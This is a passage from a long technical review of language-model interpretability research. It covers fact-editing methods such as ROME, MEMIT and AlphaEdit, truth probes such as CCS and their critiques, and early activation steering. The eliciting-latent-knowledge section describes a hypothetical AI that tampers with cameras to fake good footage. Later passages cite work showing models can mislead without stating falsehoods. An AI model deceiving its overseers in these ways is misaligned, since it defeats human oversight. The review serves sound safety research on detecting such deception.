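| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

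The other methods either failed to generalize or spread the new answer to the neighbors. Editing the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues had little effect. After the Curie edit, text from the model edited with MEND also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine, but text from the model edited with ROME did not. However, the ROME edit did introduce false details, and the generated text credited Curie with the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated after ROME and after limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but tended to find it less fluent.

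Meng and colleagues also repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and results on paraphrases were best at layer 18. Since they had found the same region by tracing, they took this as confirmation that facts are stored there.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and those of R are the gaps between the desired values and the current outputs, the change to one layer is

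Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ plays the part of C, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old associations count. MEMIT does not force the new values to be exact. It minimizes the total error on old and new associations together. In the first toy example, with C₀ as the identity, the key (1, 0) would move from (2, 0) only halfway to its target, to (1, 1.5), and the leak to (0.6, 0.8) would be half as large.

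MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. Tracing on GPT-J had suggested a role for layers 4 to 9 (3 to 8 in the paper, which counts from 0), so MEMIT edits those six layers. Layer 4 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 5 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 9 supplies the rest. The researchers recompute the activations after each step, because an edit to one layer alters the input to the next. The table gives the results for GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

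| Method | New answer preferred (%) | Also in paraphrases (%) | Neighbors still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME had begun to deteriorate by 32 edits, and after 10,000 the model chose between the old and new answers at about chance level. MEND left the model almost unchanged. Fine-tuning scored respectably in the first two columns, but the model could no longer write coherent text. MEMIT clearly worked best, although it lowered the score on the neighbors by about ten points. It also reached 97.2 percent in the first column on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

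### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME and MEMIT both edit layers selected using tracing results averaged over many facts. The averages hide large differences between facts. For some, the strongest effects are in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 of GPT-J, outside the range that MEMIT edits. If edits work by changing the place where a fact is stored, these facts should be harder to rewrite in the usual layers.

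Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each by restoring the outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at once. They then used ROME to rewrite each fact at layer 6, the default, and at eight other layers ranging from the first to the last. They scored each edit by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If the new answer's probability rose from 0.01 to 0.90, the score would be 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90.

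At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, so facts that seemed to be stored at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then tested how well the edited layer and the tracing effect predicted ROME's edit success. The layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

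Part of that lopsided result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from poor results at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The paraphrase scores are a better test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9 percent of their variation, and adding tracing raised that figure only to 30.3 percent. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held too for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, which makes it hard to argue that editing succeeds at every layer because every fact is spread across all layers.

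### Making the edit resemble the trace

Tracing damages the subject and measures what restores the true answer, whereas a normal edit leaves the subject intact and pushes the model towards a false answer. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four other editing tasks to test whether this mismatch explained their earlier result. The tasks are listed below for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The figures show how much of the variation in success the layer explained, first alone and then together with the tracing effect, when they fine-tuned five layers.

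| Task | Goal of the edit | Layer only (%) | Layer and tracing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | make "Sweden" likely | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | bring back the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | make "Spain" unlikely | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | make "Spain" likely although the subject is noisy | 63.4 | 66.6 |

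Fact forcing has no practical use, but it copies tracing almost exactly, adding the same noise to the subject and aiming for the same true answer. The largest gain from tracing, across all combinations of task and editing method, was on fact forcing, and it was only 3.2 points. With ROME, the gain on fact forcing was 0.3 points.

The erasure result is more discouraging for anyone hoping to remove dangerous knowledge by first finding where it is stored. Tracing added almost nothing when the goal was to delete a fact, the task for which knowing its location would seem most useful. However, the experiments used single, simple facts in a small model, and the edits only had to lower the probability of one answer.

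### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. The residual stream makes this plausible. If layers 16 to 20 together add a vector that favors "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 can add a larger one that favors "Paris", and the final prediction depends on the total. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that swapping layers in a transformer usually damages it badly, so it should matter where information enters the stream, which this explanation doesn't account for.

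The finding undermines the practice of using a fact's trace to choose which layer to edit, and the argument that a successful edit proves the fact was stored at that layer. Dai and colleagues had made a similar argument for their neurons, and many other researchers had checked their localization results by editing the component they had found. Tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry a fact during a normal run, and it helped researchers find the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The finding is also consistent with the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

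*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) is more favorable to tracing. The researchers applied MEMIT to judgments such as whether soil absorbs oil. Untuned GPT-2 models did poorly on this task, and tracing showed no pattern in them. After the models were fine-tuned on it, tracing showed clear peaks at the subject, the verb and the object. The researchers chose the token and layers to edit by testing candidates near these peaks on a validation set. The edited GPT-2 XL scored about 11 F1 points higher than the best fine-tuned alternative on both test collections. So average traces can at least narrow the search for a good layer. But Gupta and colleagues did not check whether the trace of an individual statement predicts where to edit it, which is what Hase and colleagues had tested.

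### Facts that follow from other facts

If an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also place it in France and recommend it to people visiting the Eiffel Tower rather than Seattle. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues called these consequences ripple effects and built the RippleEdits benchmark to test for them. They found that the leading editing methods often failed to make these related changes consistently.

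ROME's design makes this unsurprising. The optimization looks for a value that produces "Paris" after one kind of prompt, and nothing in it refers to countries or neighboring landmarks. The CounterFact scores don't reveal the problem, since paraphrased prompts test the same fact in other words. An edit can fail even when the sentence is just reversed. Changing the model's answer to "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change which landmark it gives for a city, so a researcher who wants both changes has to make two edits.

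It isn't always clear what else should change when a fact is edited. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing the winner of a 1998 basketball award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. Sensible people could disagree about whether the edited model should also output that Jordan's team never reached the finals, or that Miller played for it.

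Editing one fact can also change logically unrelated facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. This fits the toy example, where the leak depended on how similar two keys were, not on whether one fact implied the other. Researchers were still working on the problem in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) appeared.

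### Damage from repeated edits

A model that needs regular corrections accumulates these side effects. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers edited GPT-J repeatedly, one fact at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, scores on neighboring facts fell steadily. The model also lost some of the facts inserted by earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. ROME's new edits kept working perfectly until the model collapsed, so checking only the latest edit would have given no warning.

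Nishi and colleagues looked for the cause in a model small enough to examine closely, a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings. The model learned relations such as "two places clockwise in the first ring", and its representations of the entities took on the same ring shape. Because this shape encodes each entity's position, the model can infer relations that were never stated in training. After a ROME edit gave one entity a new neighbor, the rings in the representations became distorted and sometimes lost their shape completely, and the model did worse at both recall and inference. Edits that moved an entity further around the ring did more damage.

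In this artificial world every fact constrains many others, so a false one must conflict with some of them. Most facts in ordinary text are less tightly connected, so a false one may disrupt a large model less. But Nishi and colleagues found similar distortions in pretrained Llama models when they edited facts about the days of the week, which also form a ring.

### AlphaEdit

In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang and colleagues tried to prevent this damage with a stricter version of the protection that C provides in ROME. They collect a sample K₀ of keys whose outputs should stay the same, and find the directions that these keys don't use, known as the null space. A projection matrix P removes everything outside those directions. Any change of the form ΔP then gives zero when multiplied by a key in K₀, so it can't alter the layer's output for that key, however large Δ is. To find Δ, they minimize

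‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

where K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values and Kₚ holds the keys from earlier edits. The first term makes the new facts work, the second discourages changes to the earlier edits, and the third keeps the whole change small.

In the toy example, if the key to preserve is (0.6, 0.8), the only unused direction is (0.8, −0.6). Without the last term, an edit for the key (1, 0) gives the matrix [[0, 1.5], [3, −1.25]], which ROME also produced when both keys were in its sample. But a second edit, for the key (0, 1), would have to use the same direction, so it would disturb the first. A real layer has far more independent unused directions, but still a limited number.

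Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the method with the original code. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.3 percent of cases, compared with 98.9 percent in the original paper. Their scores for paraphrases and neighbors were also close to the original ones. However, the share of neighbors still correct fell from 89.5 percent before the edits to 69.0 percent after them, which shows a limit of the method's guarantee. The proof covers the keys in the sample, but not a neighbor whose key has a component outside their span.

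The method worked on some newer models but not others. It reached 99.8 percent on CounterFact with Qwen2.5 but only 45.3 percent with Google's Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a step in Gemma 2 that rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which would distort the value chosen for the edit. They also report a failure on Microsoft's Phi-3, but the evidence is doubtful. Their setup gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probabilities even before any edit, which should not happen when a competent model is tested properly.

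They then continued far beyond the 3,000 edits of the original study. This is how often each model preferred the new answer on CounterFact:

| Model | 2,000 edits (%) | 5,000 edits (%) | 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

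Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits. That could explain a decline, but not why GPT-J recovered almost completely after 5,000 more edits. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. Four quite different models fell to almost the same score at 5,000 edits, which makes a fault in the evaluation there at least as likely as a shared limit.

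The tests of general ability are more credible, because each model was tested every 1,000 edits. Llama 3 did well at first, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests but not harmless ones that sound unsafe, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, though none of the edits had anything to do with refusals. The decline was still more gradual than the collapse that Fang and colleagues had reported for earlier methods.

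The edited models also often wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits. Part of the cause was a bug in the text-generation code. When Suresh and Hariharan replaced that code, the unedited models' scores moved close to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. The researchers could not determine whether another bug or the editing itself was responsible. The main CounterFact scores can't settle this because they only compare the probabilities of two answers, and a model can rank those correctly without being able to write a sensible sentence about either.

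## 2021–2024: probing for truth

Tests of recall and of edited facts measure what a model knows by its answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to find out what a model knows when its answers may omit this knowledge. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. They used a thought experiment rather than experiments on a language model.

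In it, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, receives camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system chooses the plan whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. Some plans protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera but produce footage that looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. Its information about the tampering is called latent knowledge, and the problem is to train a second output, the reporter, to reveal it.

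Training the reporter on scenes so simple that people are sure what happened, the obvious approach, may not make it honest on harder ones, because two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and reports that the diamond is in a robber's bag. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the footage. Both answer every training question correctly, and they disagree only when the footage misleads people. If the people who label the training scenes make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

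A probe trained on statements that people have labeled true or false has the same problem. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person itself, but a model trained on human writing is likely to represent what people would say, and the probe could detect that instead of the truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

Christiano and colleagues had looked for a solution that would work in the worst case, but Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, approached the problem through experiments on existing models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels. It relies on a logical property of truth: if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong.

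Burns and colleagues turn each question into a contrast pair, one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and save the model's activation at the last token of each. The two activations differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other is false. To remove the effect of the different endings, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. They also rescale the results, though this matters less.

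Suppose the first number of an activation reflects truth and the second reflects the final word:

| Text | Correct answer? | Activation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | yes | (3, 5) | (1, 0) |
| Are cats mammals? No | no | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | no | (1, 5) | (−1, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | yes | (3, 1) | (1, 0) |

The "Yes" texts average (2, 5) and the "No" texts (2, 1), so subtracting each group's average leaves only the difference in truth. This works because the right answer is "yes" for half the questions. If it were "yes" for all of them, normalization would remove the difference in truth too.

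The probe then converts each normalized activation h into a probability p = σ(θ·h + b), where the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Writing p⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ for the "No" text, the loss for one pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which penalizes a probe for giving both texts a substantial probability. With θ = (2.2, 0) and b = 0, the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.1. The first row below shows the loss for this pair, and the other rows show the losses for other probes.

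| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the confidence loss, a probe could score perfectly by always answering 0.5, and without the consistency loss it could do so by always answering 0. To answer a question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and choose "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

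The first and last rows have the same loss but opposite answers. CCS sorts the texts into two groups but does not show which group is the true one. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that the groups could be identified without labels by joining a statement from each with "and". The combined statement must be false, so the group CCS puts it in should be the false one.

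### Accuracy against the model's own answers

Burns and colleagues mainly compared their method with zero-shot answers, which come from asking the model directly and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. They calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until the model chose each option half the time. They also trained a logistic-regression probe with labels to show how much a linear probe could extract. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets.

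| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Probe trained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

Without T5, the average gain of 4 points would be under 2 points. The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Its standard deviation across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others. After training on Amazon product reviews, CCS averaged 71.8 percent.

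"Truth" has a broad meaning in these tests. Four of the ten datasets contain questions about whether a review is positive or what topic a text is about, so a good score on them has little to do with facts about the world.

In the test closest to the original problem, Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer wrongly by putting a list of absurd answers before each question, such as a human life expectancy of ten years. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8. This seems to show that a model can retain knowledge while giving false answers. However, a list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have disrupted the model's output without leading it to imitate falsehoods. Burns and colleagues did not test any model that was actively lying, because they knew of no existing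 setup for doing so.

### What the paper cites

The motivation for CCS came from alignment research. Burns and colleagues cite the report on eliciting latent knowledge and proposals for supervising AI systems through debate and reward modeling, and they thank Christiano for discussions. They call their classifier a probe but cite neither the linguists' probing papers nor Alain and Bengio. The most closely related work they cite is a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on gender bias in word vectors. Burns and colleagues cite it for a variant of CCS that takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the top principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. They note that Bolukbasi and colleagues needed labeled word pairs, unlike their own variant.

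The linguists may have influenced "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" despite the missing citations. One of its four co-authors, Dan Klein, is a well-known researcher in natural language processing, and by 2022 training a linear classifier on a frozen model was common practice. But the paper does not discuss control tasks, selectivity or amnesic probing, and later objections to it were close to ones the linguists had already raised.

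### Finding the most prominent feature

Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features in a language model besides truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't tell truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Take an arbitrary property h, such as whether a question has an even number of words, with h = 1 if it does and h = 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is

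[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0,

and the confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so this probe answers "no" with a perfect score. Their second proof concerns probes with less extreme probabilities. Starting from any probe, one can reverse its answers on any chosen set of questions without changing the loss, once one corrects a small asymmetry in the original formula.

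These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can use only features represented along some direction in the activations, and the number of words in a question may not be represented that way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features CCS finds in practice. In one experiment they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, prompts about film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of half of them and "Shed" to the rest. CCS no longer predicted whether a review was positive any better than chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 percent accuracy.

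Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same added word, so the word alone can't give them opposite scores. The probe must have found a feature that depends on both the word and the proposed answer. This feature has one value for "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and the other value for "positive" with "Shed" and "negative" with "Banana".

A more realistic prompt described Alice, an expert whose opinion everyone copies, and stated whether she thought the review was positive. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word used for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text, which is a simpler explanation than that it had found the beliefs of a simulated character.

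Another of their experiments is harder to explain by matching words. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. It left out her answer for the final text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. Two simpler methods, clustering and the top principal component, were mostly accurate on companies too, so the result counts against CCS more than against unsupervised methods in general.

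Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the right answers, but nothing in CCS favored them over another prominent feature. CCS and the top principal component also agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would, though only CCS uses the fact that truth is consistent. In the original paper, the top principal component reached 70.1 percent accuracy, about one percentage point below CCS. The contrast pairs seem to account for most of CCS's accuracy, and the loss function for little of it.

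Burns had argued in a separate 2022 essay that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a model predicting internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. They expect the same problem to affect future methods, even ones with stricter consistency requirements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features like "Banana" by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately. It does not claim to separate a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

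### Truth probes with labels, and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected true and false statements about cities, animals, chemical elements and other subjects, and trained a small non-linear network to classify them from a language model's activations. When they tested this supervised probe on a subject missing from its training data, its accuracy averaged between 71 and 83 percent, depending on the model. Their paper's title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, overstates the result, because the model was mostly reading statements the researchers had supplied rather than lying.

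Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, noticed that the data included statements like "Penguins can fly" but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added "not" to statements in a dataset of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recall that rewording with negations also made CCS unreliable, although CCS was built on the idea that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

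To see how a probe can fail like this, suppose one number represents whether a statement is true, and a second represents whether the two things the statement mentions usually go together, as London and England do.

| Statement | True? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| London is in England | yes | (1, 1) |
| London is in Japan | no | (−1, −1) |
| London is not in Japan | yes | (1, −1) |
| London is not in England | no | (−1, 1) |

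In the first two rows, truth and association agree. The difference in means is (2, 2), which gives those statements scores of 4 and −4. But it gives both negated statements a score of 0, so the probe cannot tell which one is true. If we use all four rows to find the direction, the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0). The difference is now (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly.

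### The Geometry of Truth

Marks and Tegmark proposed an explanation of this kind for their results with LLaMA-2. They built clean sets of simple statements that placed cities in countries, translated Spanish words, or compared two numbers. They also made an opposite of each set by adding "not" or by replacing "larger" with "smaller", and joined pairs of statements about cities with "and" or "or". When they plotted the model's activations along the directions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. But the direction that separated true from false ordinary statements could differ greatly from the one that separated true from false negations, as in the toy example, where the two are at right angles.

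Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites usually transferred better than probes trained on the original statements alone. Some probes transferred between quite different subjects, such as from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, which a feature specific to numbers could not explain. To test whether the probes merely detected likely text, they trained others on passages that ended in a probable or an improbable word. These probes were poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Probability is an especially bad substitute for truth in negated sentences, since "England" may be a more likely next word than "Japan" after "London is not in".

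Before intervening, they used activation patching to find where the model held the relevant information. It was concentrated on the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. They added truth directions to the activations there in the experiment described earlier, and directions taken from statements about cities changed how the model labeled statements about Spanish words. The directions evidently affected something the model also uses to judge other kinds of statement.

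That is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it concerns one task, in which the model is prompted for the labels "true" and "false". It does not show that a model uses the same direction when it writes an essay or answers a question. Inference-time intervention, another technique from 2023, adds directions found by truth probes to a model's activations in order to make its ordinary answers more truthful.

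Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that, because their statements were simple and uncontroversial, they could not separate truth from properties such as being commonly believed or easy to verify. Levinstein and Herrmann had made the same objection to earlier probes. Adding negated statements does not answer it, because "Paris is not in Japan" is true, easy to verify and widely believed, just like "Paris is in France".

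### Othello-GPT

In a board game, researchers can define the correct internal state exactly. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million sequences of random legal moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs it traps in a line. The training data contained only the names of squares, not the board or the rules. The network's predicted moves were almost always legal, even for openings that the researchers had withheld from training, so it had not simply memorized games.

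Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe was wrong more than 20 percent of the time. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with 26.2 percent on an untrained network. As with grammar, a powerful probe might have learned to compute the board itself, so they tested whether the network used the information the probe decoded. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed color, then let the network continue. When they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, they found an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The result also held for boards that no legal game could produce, so memory of a similar game could not explain it.

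In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that an earlier linear probe of Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both players in turn, had failed because of how researchers had defined the labels. When Nanda and colleagues labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, a linear probe was right about 99 percent of the time.

The "mine/yours" and black/white labels contain the same information as long as one knows whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum and can't multiply two numbers together, so it can read m but not the color. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues changed the network's moves by adding or subtracting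 the linear probe's directions, with about as few errors as Li and colleagues' more complicated procedure.

Truth probes are harder to check than probes of Othello-GPT. Researchers can use the rules of Othello to list every legal move after changing one disc, but they can't list everything a language model should write differently after they change whether it represents a statement as true. Results from Othello-GPT also suggest that "true" and "false" might be the wrong labels, just as "black" and "white" were. A language model predicts text by many different writers, so it may represent what the current speaker would accept more directly than what is true.

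### Truth, belief and what people would say

A truth probe could therefore be tracking at least three different things. The table shows how they come apart for a hypothetical model.

| Statement | Is it true? | Does the model represent it as true? | Would a typical speaker say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | no | no | yes |
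| A wrong birth date that the model learned from a faulty web page | no | yes | no |

Most statements in the datasets resemble the first row, where a probe would get the same score by tracking any of the three. Only statements like those in the other two rows can distinguish them, and researchers rarely know how a model represents such statements. Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the probes did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt instructed the model to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths. If the probes had been measuring the model's knowledge, that instruction should not have affected their performance. The differences were less systematic in the other models.

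Which of the three matters depends on the purpose. A fact-checker needs the truth, but a lie detector needs the model's own view, since a model that gives a wrong birth date it believes is correct is mistaken, not lying. A probe that tracked this view perfectly would mislabel statements the model was wrong about, so the most accurate truth probe is not necessarily the best lie detector. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) similarly distinguishes a model's beliefs from the knowledge in it, and tests for beliefs by checking whether the model's answers stay consistent when a question is reworded or when one statement implies another.

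Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a system trained to predict words can have beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a training goal does not determine how a system achieves it, since evolution selected people for reproduction and they track the truth anyway. They propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
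- Coherence: it gives compatible results for rewordings, negations and combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

The four standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use can each be met to different degrees, and none is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell selected their probe for accuracy, and CCS selected its probe for a form of coherence, but both probes failed on negations. Marks and Tegmark have some evidence on all four standards, though only for simple statements. Even together, the standards narrow the choice of representation without excluding the human simulator, which represents what most people believe. Such a representation could be accurate, fairly coherent and uniform, and a model would certainly use it to predict text.

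They also leave open how a probe should classify a statement that the model represents as neither true nor false. A two-way classifier has to label every statement true or false, including statements about people who don't appear in the model's training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore train a probe with a third category for statements that the model represents as neither.

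The ambiguity becomes more serious when a model has a reason to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe fitted only on cases where a model is supposed to answer truthfully can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can mislead people without stating anything false, so even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs would miss some deception.

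## 2022–2025: changing behaviour by adding vectors

If a direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones, adding that direction to the activations as the model writes might make its answers more truthful. Researchers had already changed internal vectors to correct verb agreement with a probe or to remove a gender direction. From 2022, they tried to use the same arithmetic to control what large language models write.

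### One vector for one sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a single vector could make a frozen model produce a chosen sentence. They used a small GPT-2 with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. For each target sentence they began with a random vector z and used gradient descent to maximize

log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + …

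where x₁, x₂ and so on are the sentence's tokens. Then they gave the model only a marker for the beginning of a text, added z to its activations, and let it write. They scored the output with BLEU, which compares short runs of words with the target and goes up to 100. With z in the middle layers, the score was 100 when they added it at every token and still above 99 when they added it only at the first. With z at the word vectors the score was 34, and just before the output it was 7.

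The result is less informative than it looks, because the vector might simply contain the sentence. Subramani and colleagues tested this with strings of random tokens, which were harder to recover than sentences from books, so the vectors do rely partly on what the model has learned about language. But they estimate that a vector takes up 1,536 bytes and the text of a 128-word sequence only about 896, so a vector has room for the whole text. An optimized vector can therefore supply some of the information itself instead of drawing it from the model, much as a powerful probe can learn a task itself.

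Their second experiment is closer to later steering. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant and shop reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added or subtracted multiples of the difference from the vectors of new sentences. Adding 1.5 times the difference changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting 1.5 times the difference turned praise for a taste into repetitive text about bitterness, and it took a multiple of 2 to produce a fluent complaint. The method applies the king-and-queen arithmetic to whole sentences, and it did about as well as a network that other researchers had trained specifically to change sentiment.

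### Turning a truth probe into a control

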